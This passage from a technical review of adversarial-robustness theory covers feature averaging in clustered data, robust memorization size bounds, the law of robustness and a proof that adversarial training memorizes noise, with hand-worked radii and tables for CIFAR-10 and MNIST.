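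*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both limits by replacing each point with a Gaussian cluster. The $k$ centers $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in each coordinate. The training set must contain at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, enough to include every cluster, and can be far larger than $d$. Every KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but adding a single vector along $\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, with length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, changes almost all of those predictions. A network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, so the fragility comes from how the network learns.

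The theorem of Frei and colleagues assumes an inequality that, for ten perpendicular clusters with $\sigma = 1$, holds only above about 50 million dimensions. It also describes the limit of endless training, which a network can approach very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyze a network with two neurons and two training points, where the limit is the most robust solution. The distance to the best margin shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A result about the limit may therefore be a poor guide to a network trained for a realistic time.

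### How neurons come to average the centers

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, avoid this problem by following gradient descent step by step. Their centers are exactly perpendicular and $\sigma = 1$. The network has $m$ positive neurons, which add to the output, and $m$ negative neurons, which subtract from it. Training changes only the hidden layer. They prove that after about $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size, every positive neuron is close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centers, and every negative neuron is close to a multiple of the sum of the negative centers. This remains true until the number of steps is exponential in roughly $\sqrt k$. During this period, clean accuracy is nearly perfect, and robust accuracy at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is nearly zero.

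The proof tracks how much of each center a neuron contains. For a positive neuron and a positive cluster $j$, call this amount $\lambda_j$. Each step adds

$$\Delta\lambda_j = \frac{\eta d}{nm}\sum_{i \in \text{cluster } j} g_i\, \mathbf 1\{\text{example } i \text{ activates the neuron}\}, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

At random initialization, each neuron responds to some examples from every cluster, so the first step adds some of every positive center to every positive neuron. The initial weights are tiny, so this step outweighs them, and from then on every positive example activates all the positive neurons. The factor $g_i$ is larger for examples the network fits less well, so if one cluster's $\lambda_j$ falls behind, it grows faster and catches up. The $\lambda_j$ therefore stay nearly equal and grow roughly as $\log(\eta t)$.

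A small lead determines the outcome in the patch model, but it gives no advantage here because a plain ReLU has the same slope for every positive response.

The average direction also fits the definition of a non-robust feature, even though training forms it from robust ones. Every input of a class with $r$ clusters has a component along it, but only of size $\sqrt{d/r}$, which an attacker can erase. The dense mixtures in *Feature Purification* also lie along an average of the data, but they are only a small part of each neuron, whereas here the average is almost all of the neuron.

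Li and colleagues still saw averaging in simulations with ten clusters and $d = 3072$, far below the dimension that the theorem requires. It persisted when they raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 50,000 or gave the centers unequal lengths, but it depended on small steps and small starting weights.

### The radii worked by hand

We can work out the successful attack exactly by leaving out the noise. Let $J_+$ and $J_-$ be the sets of positive and negative clusters. Up to scale, the averaged classifier is

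$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big\langle \sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j,\, x\Big\rangle\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big\langle \sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j,\, x\Big\rangle\Big).$$

On the positive center $\mu_1$, the first term is $d$ and the second is 0. An attacker subtracts $a\mu_j$ for every positive center and adds $a\mu_j$ for every negative one. The first term falls to $d(1 - a|J_+|)$ and the second rises to $da|J_-|$, so they are equal when $a = 1/k$. Since the perturbation has $k$ perpendicular parts of length $a\sqrt d$, its total length is then $\sqrt{d/k}$. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) proves that this is also the critical radius with noise in high dimension, so the classifier withstands any slightly smaller attack.

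Two centers are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations larger than half that distance, $\sqrt{d/2}$. A network with one neuron per cluster does not necessarily reach this radius. If it just adds the ReLU outputs of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones, an attacker can remove a little of $\mu_1$ and add a little of every negative center, and the many small responses add up. With equally many clusters in each class, this attack succeeds at $\sqrt{d/(1+k/2)}$, which for large $k$ is only about 1.4 times the radius that breaks the averaged classifier.

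The network also has to suppress small responses. Li and colleagues' robust construction subtracts a threshold of $d/2$ inside each neuron, which keeps the output positive up to a radius of $\sqrt{d}/2$. Min and Vidal instead raise each response to a power of at least 2, which reaches the limit of $\sqrt{d/2}$. The table gives the radii for $d = 3072$, the number of color values in a CIFAR-10 image, where each center has length 55.4.

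| Classifier | Breaking radius, $k=10$ | Breaking radius, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged centers | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, outputs summed | 22.6 | 7.8 |
| One neuron per cluster, threshold $d/2$ | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| One neuron per cluster, responses squared or cubed | 39.2 | 39.2 |

### Labeling the data by cluster

With two labels, all the positive clusters push a positive neuron in the same direction. If each cluster has its own label, an example from cluster 2 counts against the neurons for cluster 1. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent on these $k$ labels gives each neuron its own center. For the original two-label task, they add the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. This classifier keeps nearly perfect accuracy under attacks up to a fixed fraction of $\sqrt d$ ($\sqrt d/10$ in the proof). The exponentials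 in the probabilities suppress small responses, so the neurons need no threshold.

A network can fit finer labels and still be non-robust. Li and colleagues construct a network whose neuron for cluster $j$ points along $\mu_j$ plus the sum of all the centers in the same class. It fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, but an attack of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools it. Gradient descent from a small random start does not find this network, so the theorem depends on how the network is trained as well as on the labels.

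An experiment on images merged the first five classes of CIFAR-10 into one class and the last five into another. It used a new two-layer network on top of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, and defined each original class's center as its average ResNet output. After training on the two merged labels, each neuron aligned about equally with all five centers in its merged class. After training on the ten original labels, each group of neurons aligned with its own center. The same pattern appeared with features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. In both cases the clusters were in a trained network's features, so these experiments do not show averaging in pixels.

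Li and colleagues tested robustness by training ResNet-18 networks from scratch on the same split of CIFAR-10 and on odd against even digits in MNIST. On both datasets, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks both reduced accuracy less for the networks with ten labels than for those with two. This is evidence for the prediction, although PGD can miss successful attacks. The experiment also departs from the theorem, because they scored the ten-label networks by summing raw outputs instead of probabilities. For their simulated clusters, this scoring corresponds to the second row of the table, where the expected gain is from 17.5 to 22.6 rather than to 39.2.

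Adversarial training with only two labels also moved the neurons toward separate cluster centers in the simulated data. It separated the neurons less cleanly than training with cluster labels did, and the resulting network was slightly less robust. The best training radius was 40, very close to 39.2, the radius beyond which no classifier can succeed.

### An activation that keeps the clusters apart

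Min and Vidal get separate neurons from the original two labels by changing the activation. They replace the ReLU response with

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w, x\rangle)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which for an input of length 1 is the usual response multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$. Early in training, each cluster of the neuron's class pulls the neuron with a strength proportional to the same factor. With $p = 1$, all the clusters that activate the neuron pull equally, and it turns toward their average. With $p = 3$, a center at cosine 0.6 pulls four times as hard as one at cosine 0.3, so the neuron turns toward the nearest center.

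They conjectured that small random starting weights lead to the averaged classifier for $p = 1$ and to separate centers for $p \ge 3$. Li and colleagues proved the first half for a network with a fixed output layer. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the second half for $p > 2$. They showed that the network gets close to the $\sqrt{d/2}$ robustness limit without training on adversarial examples. Their proof assumes the squared loss, tight clusters, and neurons that each start clearly closer to one center than to the others. Random weights in high dimension do not meet that last condition, but in their simulations random starts led to the same classifier. Making a plain ReLU network deeper or switching to the tanh activation did not help in these simulations.

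When classifying MNIST digits as odd or even in the 2024 paper, networks with larger $p$ were more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the networks' neurons did not learn individual digits, so the proof does not explain the gain. Robustness also improved on the ordinary ten-digit task, which merges no classes. The theory may fit the features of pretrained networks better than pixels, because those features form rough clusters. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use that structure to certify robustness, which means guaranteeing a radius within which no attack succeeds.

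### Where the two accounts differ

If averaging causes the non-robustness, relabeling by cluster should make standard training robust. In the patch model, relabeling should make no difference as long as each finer class has its own weak feature in most of its patches. The weak feature would still have the larger growth coefficient, and Li and Li's theorem allows many classes. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results favor averaging, but not decisively, because the patch model would also predict a benefit if the finer classes shared their weak features and differed in their strong ones. The weak features would then no longer distinguish those classes.

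Averaging alone does not explain why networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels are still easy to attack. The explanation also has to assume that each class contains further clusters that the labels do not separate, such as different views or parts of an object. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labels for object parts improved robustness, which fits this assumption.

Another test could use inputs that contain only a robust feature. A standard network in the patch model should do badly on them because it has barely learned the strong feature, while an averaged network correctly classifies an input that is just a cluster center. One fixed vector, up to sign, works as an attack against an averaged network on almost every input, and the length it needs shrinks as the number of clusters grows. But in the patch model, the attacker has to know which patches of the input are weak.

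Changing the activation does not distinguish between the two accounts, because both would predict Min and Vidal's gains on MNIST. In the patch simulation, replacing the cubic activation with a fifth power would raise the strong feature's growth coefficient from 8 to 32 and leave the weak feature's at 15, so standard training would learn the strong feature.

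## The network size needed for clean accuracy, memorization and robustness

In the cluster data of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, a small robust network exists, but standard training does not find it. Li and Li (2025) consider the case where a robust network would have to be enormous. They argue that a network needs few extra weights to classify its training points robustly, but can need exponentially many to be robust on new data. They suggest that this difference may lead adversarial training to clean generalization with robust overfitting (CGRO).

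### The definition and its three assumptions

Let $D$ be the number of coordinates in a whole input and $N$ the number of training examples. For a data distribution $\mathcal D$ and a training set $S$, a classifier $f$ is a CGRO classifier if

$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(f) = o(1), \qquad \widehat{\mathcal L}^{\,p,\epsilon}_{S}(f) = o(1), \qquad \mathcal L^{\,p,\epsilon}_{\mathcal D}(f) = \Omega(1).$$

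These are the clean test error, the robust training error and the robust test error at $\ell_p$ radius $\epsilon$. An $o(1)$ error goes to zero as $D$ grows, and an $\Omega(1)$ error stays above a positive constant. The definition depends only on these errors, so a hand-constructed network can also be a CGRO classifier.

Li and Li assume that every coordinate stays within a fixed range. They also assume that inputs from opposite classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, so that a robust classifier can exist. To show that real images meet this condition, they cite Yang and colleagues, who found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in $\ell_\infty$ norm, on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 requires only 0.063. Finally, they assume that there is a ReLU network $f_{\text{clean}}$ of the familiar kind that is accurate but easy to attack. It has a number of weights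 polynomial in $D$, almost no clean test error, and a robust test error above a constant.

### A classifier that stores its training set

Lemma 4.5 constructs a CGRO classifier from $f_{\text{clean}}$. The classifier outputs the label $y_i$ inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each training point $x_i$, and follows $f_{\text{clean}}$ everywhere else. An attacked training example never leaves its own ball, so the robust training error is zero. A new clean input outside the balls gets the prediction of $f_{\text{clean}}$, which is almost always correct. A new clean input inside a ball also gets the right label, because every input of the opposite class is more than $2\epsilon$ from the center. A perturbed new input usually falls outside the balls, so attacks on new inputs succeed about as often as they do against $f_{\text{clean}}$.

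Balls with opposite labels cannot meet, because their centers are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Li and Li conclude that all the balls are disjoint, but their assumption does not separate examples of the same class. Overlaps within a class do no harm to the classifier as described. They can do harm in the formula that Li and Li turn into a network:

$$f_S(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)\,\mathbf 1\{\|x - x_i\|_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

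In a single ball, $f_{\text{clean}}$ cancels and the output is $y_i$. Where two balls with label $+1$ overlap, the output is $2 - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$, which has the wrong sign if $f_{\text{clean}}(x) = 3$. Two more ReLU units fix this by clipping $f_{\text{clean}}$ to the range from $-1$ to $1$.

The lemma also needs attacked new inputs to usually fall outside the training balls, which the three assumptions don't guarantee. If each class were a single point, for example, the training set would soon contain both points, and $f_S$ would be robust on new data as well. The condition is plausible for photographs, since a new one is hardly ever within 8/255 of a training photograph at every pixel. But the lemma doesn't explain why the classifier fails on new data under attack, because it assumes a fragile $f_{\text{clean}}$, from which $f_S$ inherits its fragility.

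To turn $f_S$ into a ReLU network, Li and Li approximate its parts. The squared $\ell_2$ distance to $x_i$ is a sum of $D$ squares. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the network can only approximate a square, but each additional layer can double the number of pieces and cut the error by a factor of four. The number of weights per square therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision. (For $\ell_\infty$, the distance is a maximum of absolute values, which ReLU units compute exactly.) An indicator jumps from 1 to 0, which a continuous network cannot do, so a ramp made of two ReLU units replaces it:

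$$h(s) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(b - s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - s)}{b - a}.$$

Here $s$ is the squared distance, $a$ is just above $\epsilon^2$ and $b$ is slightly larger. The ramp equals 1 up to $a$, then falls linearly to 0 at $b$ and stays there. The classes are far enough apart that ramps of opposite classes don't touch. One more small network per training point multiplies $h$ by $y_i - f_{\text{clean}}$.

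Each of the $N$ training points requires about $D$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. By Theorem 4.4, the whole CGRO classifier needs at most $\text{poly}(D) + \tilde O(ND)$ weights, where the tilde hides those factors.

### The cost of memorization on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3072 color values each, so $ND$, the number of color values in the whole training set, is about 154 million. The construction in effect stores a copy of every training image and compares each input with all of them.

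Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that about $ND$ weights are enough to robustly memorize a training set of $N$ examples with $D$ input dimensions. They also proved that the worst training sets require at least order $\sqrt{ND}$ weights, which is about 12,000 for CIFAR-10. They counted only non-zero weights. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) point out in *The Cost of Robustness* that ordinary layers also store the zeros, which raises the sufficient number to about $ND^2$.

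Kim and colleagues also worked out how the number of weights needed depends on the radius. Let $\rho$ be the $\ell_2$ radius divided by half the smallest distance between opposite classes, so that no classifier can be robust beyond $\rho = 1$. Unless $\rho$ is very small, about $ND\rho^2$ non-zero weights are enough, or $ND^2\rho^4$ weights counting zeros. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10 and $\rho = 0.3$, that is 14 million non-zero weights, or 3.8 billion in total. At extremely small radii, robust memorization needs no more weights than ordinary memorization, which needs only about $\sqrt N$.

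Kim and colleagues found that some training sets also require a minimum width, with at least $\rho^2 D$ units in the first layer when $N > D$. A narrower first layer gives the same output for some pair of points in the balls of opposite classes, so later layers can't tell them apart. At $\rho = 0.3$, the first layer needs at least 850,000 weights, far below the 3.8 billion known to be enough.

### Why robustness on new data can cost exponentially more

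Theorem 4.7 shows that, for some distribution satisfying all three assumptions, every ReLU network whose number of weights is less than exponential in $D$ has a robust test error above a constant.

The proof extends a construction by Li, Jin and colleagues. It uses a grid with $K$ values along each of the first $D-1$ coordinates, and an arbitrary table $\varphi$ that assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each grid position. Each position has one data point, whose last coordinate is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon_0\varphi$ for some tiny $\epsilon_0$. The last coordinate alone classifies the clean data perfectly, but it is a non-robust feature. When $\epsilon_0$ is smaller than the perturbation radius, an attacker can set the last coordinate of every point to $\tfrac12$. The only robust information is the grid position, so a robust classifier must reproduce the table, which need not have any pattern that a network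 could exploit.

Reproducing arbitrary tables takes a large network. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points to which the family can give every possible labeling. For ReLU networks, it is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Suppose that for every table, some network with $M$ weights could robustly classify the data. All of these networks fit inside one larger architecture with about $M^3$ weights, which could then label the $K^{D-1}$ grid points in every possible way. Its VC dimension would be at least $K^{D-1}$, so $M$ must be exponential in $D$. With 10% errors allowed, a counting argument still gives a VC dimension of at least $0.05K^{D-1}$, so $M$ must still be exponential in $D$.

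With $D = 3072$ and classes 0.2 apart, $K$ is 5, so the table has more than $10^{2100}$ entries and the bound exceeds $10^{350}$ weights. The bound holds for arbitrarily small radii and for any other kind of model whose VC dimension is polynomial in its number of parameters.

Li and Li replace the linear clean classifier with a general ReLU network and place the grid where the network's decision boundary is flat. As stated, however, their theorem requires only one bad distribution, which the 2022 construction already provides.

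Nobody has shown that photographs resemble this distribution, in which neighboring grid positions have unrelated labels. Li, Jin and colleagues also consider data on a surface of much lower dimension $k$ and prove that the necessary size can still be exponential in $k$. Their lower bound is of order

$$\big(2\epsilon\sqrt{D/k}\big)^{-k/2},$$

which grows with $k$ only if the quantity in brackets is below 1. MNIST has $D = 784$ and, by the estimate they cite, $k$ of about 10. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, the classes must be at least 0.6 apart, so the bracket is 5.3 and the bound is less than one weight.

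CGRO can also occur without a shortage of capacity. In the patch data of Li and Li's theorem on training, a single filter aligned with the signal would withstand the attacks they allow, but the network still memorizes its training data under adversarial training.

### The law of robustness

The product $ND$ also appears in a result that makes no reference to attacks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the $\ell_2$ change in the input that causes it. They prove that if a model with $M$ parameters fits $N$ noisy labels more closely than the noise level, then, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the noise,

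$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{ND}{M}}.$$

A model with as many parameters as CIFAR-10 has training examples ($M = N$) must have $L$ of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. To keep $L$ constant, a model needs about $ND$ parameters.

The theorem assumes that the parameters are at most polynomial in size and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any slowly varying function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, as on a high-dimensional sphere. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore fits $N$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-ND/L^2}$. A model with $M$ parameters can represent roughly $e^M$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $M$ is at least $ND/L^2$.

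This many parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke put a smooth bump of height $y_i$ on each training point, which takes $N(D+1)$ numbers. On the sphere, a new input typically falls outside every bump, so the function outputs zero. The function is smooth and fits every label, but it does not generalize to new data. The law limits how robustly a model can fit its training set, but it does not guarantee any robust test accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between robust fitting and robust test accuracy an open problem. They also note that a model can avoid this limit if training stops before it fits the noise, which agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that early stopping helps.

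Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten multiplies their Lipschitz constant by ten without changing any predictions, so the constant can be misleading. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This measure is closer to robust test accuracy because the average also covers new inputs. Under similar assumptions, they prove that a classifier that fits noisy labels has an average distance of at most order $\sqrt{M/(ND)}$ in high dimension. A large distance therefore again requires about $ND$ parameters, but no result shows that this many are sufficient.

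Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, where robust test accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. They assumed that MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and predicted that 1 to 10 million weights would be needed. They call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments do show that high robust accuracy on MNIST does not require a network whose size is exponential in the number of pixels, which is 784.

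### Adversarial training at different widths

Gradient descent may not find a small memorizing network even if one exists. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers one link between network size and training by arguing that networks fit simple features first and ignore robust features that are more complex. Li and Li looked for evidence in networks of different widths, using PGD to train LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST at radius 0.3 and WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

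| Network and data | Width factor | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1, 4 and 8 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.70% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 12 | 95.06% | 77.96% | 99.30% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 16 | 94.85% | 83.43% | 99.50% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 82.56% | 43.39% | 64.19% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 84.92% | 43.74% | 79.82% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 85.83% | 46.25% | 97.37% |
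| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.05% | 50.08% | 99.57% |

After adversarial training, the three smallest LeNets predicted the same digit for every image, although standard training at those sizes gives an accurate clean classifier. This fits the claim that robust memorization takes more capacity than clean accuracy. It also shows that adversarial training does not default to $f_{\text{clean}}$ when the network is too small. A constant prediction stays correct for every image of one digit under any attack, so it can have higher robust accuracy than $f_{\text{clean}}$, which may misclassify every attacked image.

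On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised robust training accuracy by 35 points but robust test accuracy by less than 7. The gap between them grew from 21 points to 51 at width 5, then shrank to 49 at width 10. The width-10 network has about 46 million weights and the width-5 network about a quarter as many, too few to store a copy of every training image. These networks therefore fit their training images under attack with fewer weights than the construction in Lemma 4.5 would need.

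Li and Li also measured how steeply the loss changes around each image. After adversarial training, the loss was nearly flat within the training radius of a training image and steep beyond it, much like the edge of a ball in $f_S$. Any network trained at one fixed radius might show this, so the comparison with test images is more informative. During training on CIFAR-10, the loss became flatter around the training images but steeper around the test images, even within the radius.

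## How adversarial training comes to memorize its training points

The size bounds do not show which network gradient descent finds. Li and Li (2025) follow adversarial training step by step on patch data and prove that it ends in memorization. The network learns the signal only well enough to classify clean inputs, but fits the attacked training examples by memorizing their noise.

### A signal that the attack almost erases

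The data follow the simple two-class patch model. One patch is the signal $\alpha y u$, and the others are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, perpendicular to $u$. The data have no weak class feature, so a filter can only learn the signal or memorize noise.

The activation is a power $z^q$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. Each filter has a mirror image that enters the output with the opposite sign, so for odd $q$ the network reduces, up to a constant factor, to

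$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^q.$$

The training loss mixes clean and attacked examples:

$$L = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell(X_i) + \lambda\,\ell(X_i^{\text{adv}})\Big], \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss. To keep the analysis simple, Li and Li let the training attack change only the signal patch, and only along $u$. The worst perturbation of this kind shrinks the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \epsilon$ and leaves the noise as it was.

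The most important part of their Assumption 5.7 is the radius,

$$\epsilon = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt d\,\text{polylog}(d)}\Big),$$

where polylog$(d)$ is a power of $\log d$. Without the logarithms, the attack removes 90% of the signal when $d = 100$ and 99% when $d = 10{,}000$. The signal still counts as a robust feature, but only just. In the pair's 2024 paper, where adversarial training learns the robust features, the radius is well below their strength.

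The assumption also requires $c_\alpha + c_p > 1/2$, where $\alpha$ grows as $d^{c_\alpha}$ and $\sigma$ shrinks as $d^{-c_p}$, so the signal length $\alpha$ outgrows the noise length $\sigma\sqrt d$. The number of filters is proportional to $N$, and the initial weights have standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

### What the network has learned at the end

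Two sums describe what the network has learned. One measures the signal and the other the noise of training example $i$:

$$U = \sum_r \langle w_r, u\rangle^q, \qquad V_i = \sum_r\sum_{p}\langle w_r, y_i\,\xi_{i,p}\rangle^q,$$

where $p$ runs over the noise patches. The margin $y_i f(X_i)$ is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. It equals $\alpha^q U + V_i$ on the clean example and $(\alpha-\epsilon)^q U + V_i$ on the attacked one.

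Theorem 5.9 states that after polynomially many steps, with high probability, $U$ is of order $\alpha^{-q}$ and every $V_i$ is of order 1. Clean test error and robust training error go to zero, but robust test error is at least $1/2 - o(1)$, so the trained network is a CGRO classifier.

### The three phases of training

Li and Li write out the proof for $q = 3$. The change in one filter's alignment $A = \langle w, u\rangle$ with the signal is

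$$\Delta A = 3\eta A^2\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\alpha^3\, g + \lambda\,(\alpha-\epsilon)^3\, g^{\text{adv}}\Big],$$

where $g$ and $g^{\text{adv}}$ are averages of $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$ over the clean and the attacked training examples. Both start near one half and fall toward zero as the network fits the examples. For the filter's alignment $\nu_i = y_i\langle w, \xi_i\rangle$ with a noise patch of example $i$, the change is approximately

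$$\Delta \nu_i \approx \frac{3\eta\,\sigma^2 d}{N}\,\nu_i^2\Big[(1-\lambda)\,g_i + \lambda\, g_i^{\text{adv}}\Big].$$

Here $\sigma^2 d$ is the squared length of the patch, and the factor $1/N$ again appears because only one training example contains this noise. The attack does not change the noise patches, so an attacked example moves the filter along its noise as much as a clean example with the same margin would.

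In the first phase, the network learns the signal from the clean examples. Lemma 5.11 shows that $A$ increases at each step by at least an amount proportional to $A^2$, as in the pair's other patch model. After about $1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)$ steps, the best-placed filter reaches an alignment of order $1/\alpha$, so $\alpha A$ is of order 1, which is enough to classify clean inputs.

The signal then stalls. The clean examples now have positive margins, so $g$ shrinks exponentially as those margins grow. The attacked examples still have margins near zero, so $g^{\text{adv}}$ is still close to one half, but its coefficient $(\alpha-\epsilon)^3$ is smaller than $\alpha^3$ by a factor of $d^{3/2}$, or 1,000 when $d = 100$. Lemma 5.12 bounds $A$ by about $1/\alpha$ plus the total contribution from the attacked examples, which is scaled by this small coefficient. Once the network has memorized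 the examples, $g^{\text{adv}}$ also falls, and the attacked examples contribute less and less.

Meanwhile, the noise alignments grow slowly. Lemma 5.13 shows that their growth rate is also proportional to their squares, apart from a disturbance of at most about $P\sigma^2\sqrt d/\alpha$ caused by small overlaps between different noise vectors. Because the signal is longer than the noise, the filter best aligned with each noise patch starts with an alignment larger than this disturbance. After about $N/(\eta\sigma_0\sigma^3d^{3/2})$ steps, every $V_i$ is of order 1, and the network classifies every training example correctly even when the attack has removed most of the example's signal.

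Li and Li prove that the loss then goes to zero by showing that the norm of the gradient is at least a constant times the loss, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck where the loss is still large, even though the problem is not convex. Each step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the loss, so after $t$ further steps the loss is at most of order $1/(\eta t)$.

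The factor $1/N$ prevented memorization in the 2024 model, but here it only delays memorization, because the attacked examples stay unfitted until the noise alignments have grown.

### Why clean accuracy survives and robust accuracy does not

For $q = 3$ and $d = 100$, ignoring logarithms, the signal contributes $\alpha^3U \approx 1$ to the margin of a clean input at the end of training. The attack leaves a tenth of the signal, and the activation cubes it, so the signal contributes only $0.1^3 = 0.001$ to the margin of an attacked input.

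An attacked training example also contains its memorized noise, which contributes about 1. No filter has memorized the noise in a new example. A filter that responds with 1 to its memorized noise typically responds to new noise with about $1/\sqrt d = 0.1$, which cubing reduces to 0.001, with a random sign. If 20 filters have each memorized one example, their responses to a new input add up to roughly ±0.004.

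| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, clean | 1 | 1 | Correct |
| Training example, attacked | 0.001 | 1 | Correct |
| New example, clean | 1 | about ±0.004 | Correct |
| New example, attacked | 0.001 | about ±0.004 | Close to a coin flip |

This also explains why the radius in Assumption 5.7 must be so close to $\alpha$. The fraction of the signal that survives the attack is about $1/\sqrt d$, which is also the typical overlap between two noise vectors relative to their squared length. The logarithms in the assumption make the surviving signal slightly smaller, so the random part determines the prediction. With a radius of $\alpha/2$, the same $U$ would leave a contribution of 0.125, far more than the noise on a new input.

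### The simulation

Li and Li tested the theorem in a small experiment with $d = 100$, two patches per input, 20 training examples and 10 filters. The signal strength was 10 and the noise had standard deviation 1, so signal and noise patches both had a length of about 10. They gave the attacked examples a weight of $\lambda = 0.9$ and trained for 100 steps of size 0.1. Accuracy on the training examples reached 100%, both clean and under a PGD attack. On new examples, it was 98.5% clean and 17.5% under attack. The signal and noise sums grew in the order the proof predicts.

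We can check this order by hand. The clean examples give the signal a growth coefficient of $0.1 \times 10^3 = 100$. If we divide a noise alignment by the length of the noise patch, it is on the same scale as $A$ and has a growth coefficient of $10^3/20 = 50$. The best of the ten filters starts with an alignment of about 0.015 in either direction. With $3\eta g = 0.15$, the signal should start growing rapidly after roughly five steps and the noise after roughly ten.

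However, the radius in the simulation was 10, equal to the signal strength, so an attacker could set the signal patch to zero in both classes and leave only noise unrelated to the label. No classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy on new data, and memorization was the only way to fit the attacked training examples. The theorem requires a smaller radius, about 9 at this dimension if logarithmic factors are ignored, and a network could still have learned to rely on the signal at that radius. The simulation therefore doesn't test the theorem's most surprising claim, that the network memorizes even when it could have learned robustly.

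Erasing the signal alone would leave accuracy near 50%, not 17.5%, so the PGD attack probably changed the noise patches too. A radius of 10 is enough to erase either the signal or the noise from a training example, but not both, which may be why the model remained robust on the training examples.

With a radius of 9, the network would probably still have memorized. When the signal stalls, $A$ is about 0.1 and the attacked examples give it a growth coefficient of $0.9 \times 1^3 = 0.9$, so its relative growth rate is proportional to 0.09. By then the noise alignment has about doubled, to 0.03. Its coefficient is 50, so its relative growth rate is proportional to 1.5, roughly 17 times as high. But the noise coefficient is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. By the same estimate, the two rates would be equal at a little under 200 examples, and with many more examples the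 network would learn the signal robustly. Theorem 5.9 specifies only that $N$ is polynomial in $d$, but one step of its proof requires the total push from the attacked signal to stay small until memorization is complete, which limits how large $N$ can be.

### The clean examples and the restricted attack

In the proof, clean accuracy comes from the part of the loss computed on clean examples. Ordinary PGD training uses only attacked examples, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, a value the theorem excludes. With the simulation's settings and a radius of 9, the signal's growth coefficient would then fall from about 100 to 1, while the noise coefficient would stay at 50. The network would memorize its training examples before it learned the signal, and clean accuracy on new data would also be poor. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks of Rice and colleagues, which Li and Li set out to explain, stayed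 above 80% clean accuracy after training only on attacked images. Those networks must have learned something from the attacked images that also works on clean ones. In the patch model, attacked examples contain very little that would work on both when the radius is this close to the signal strength.

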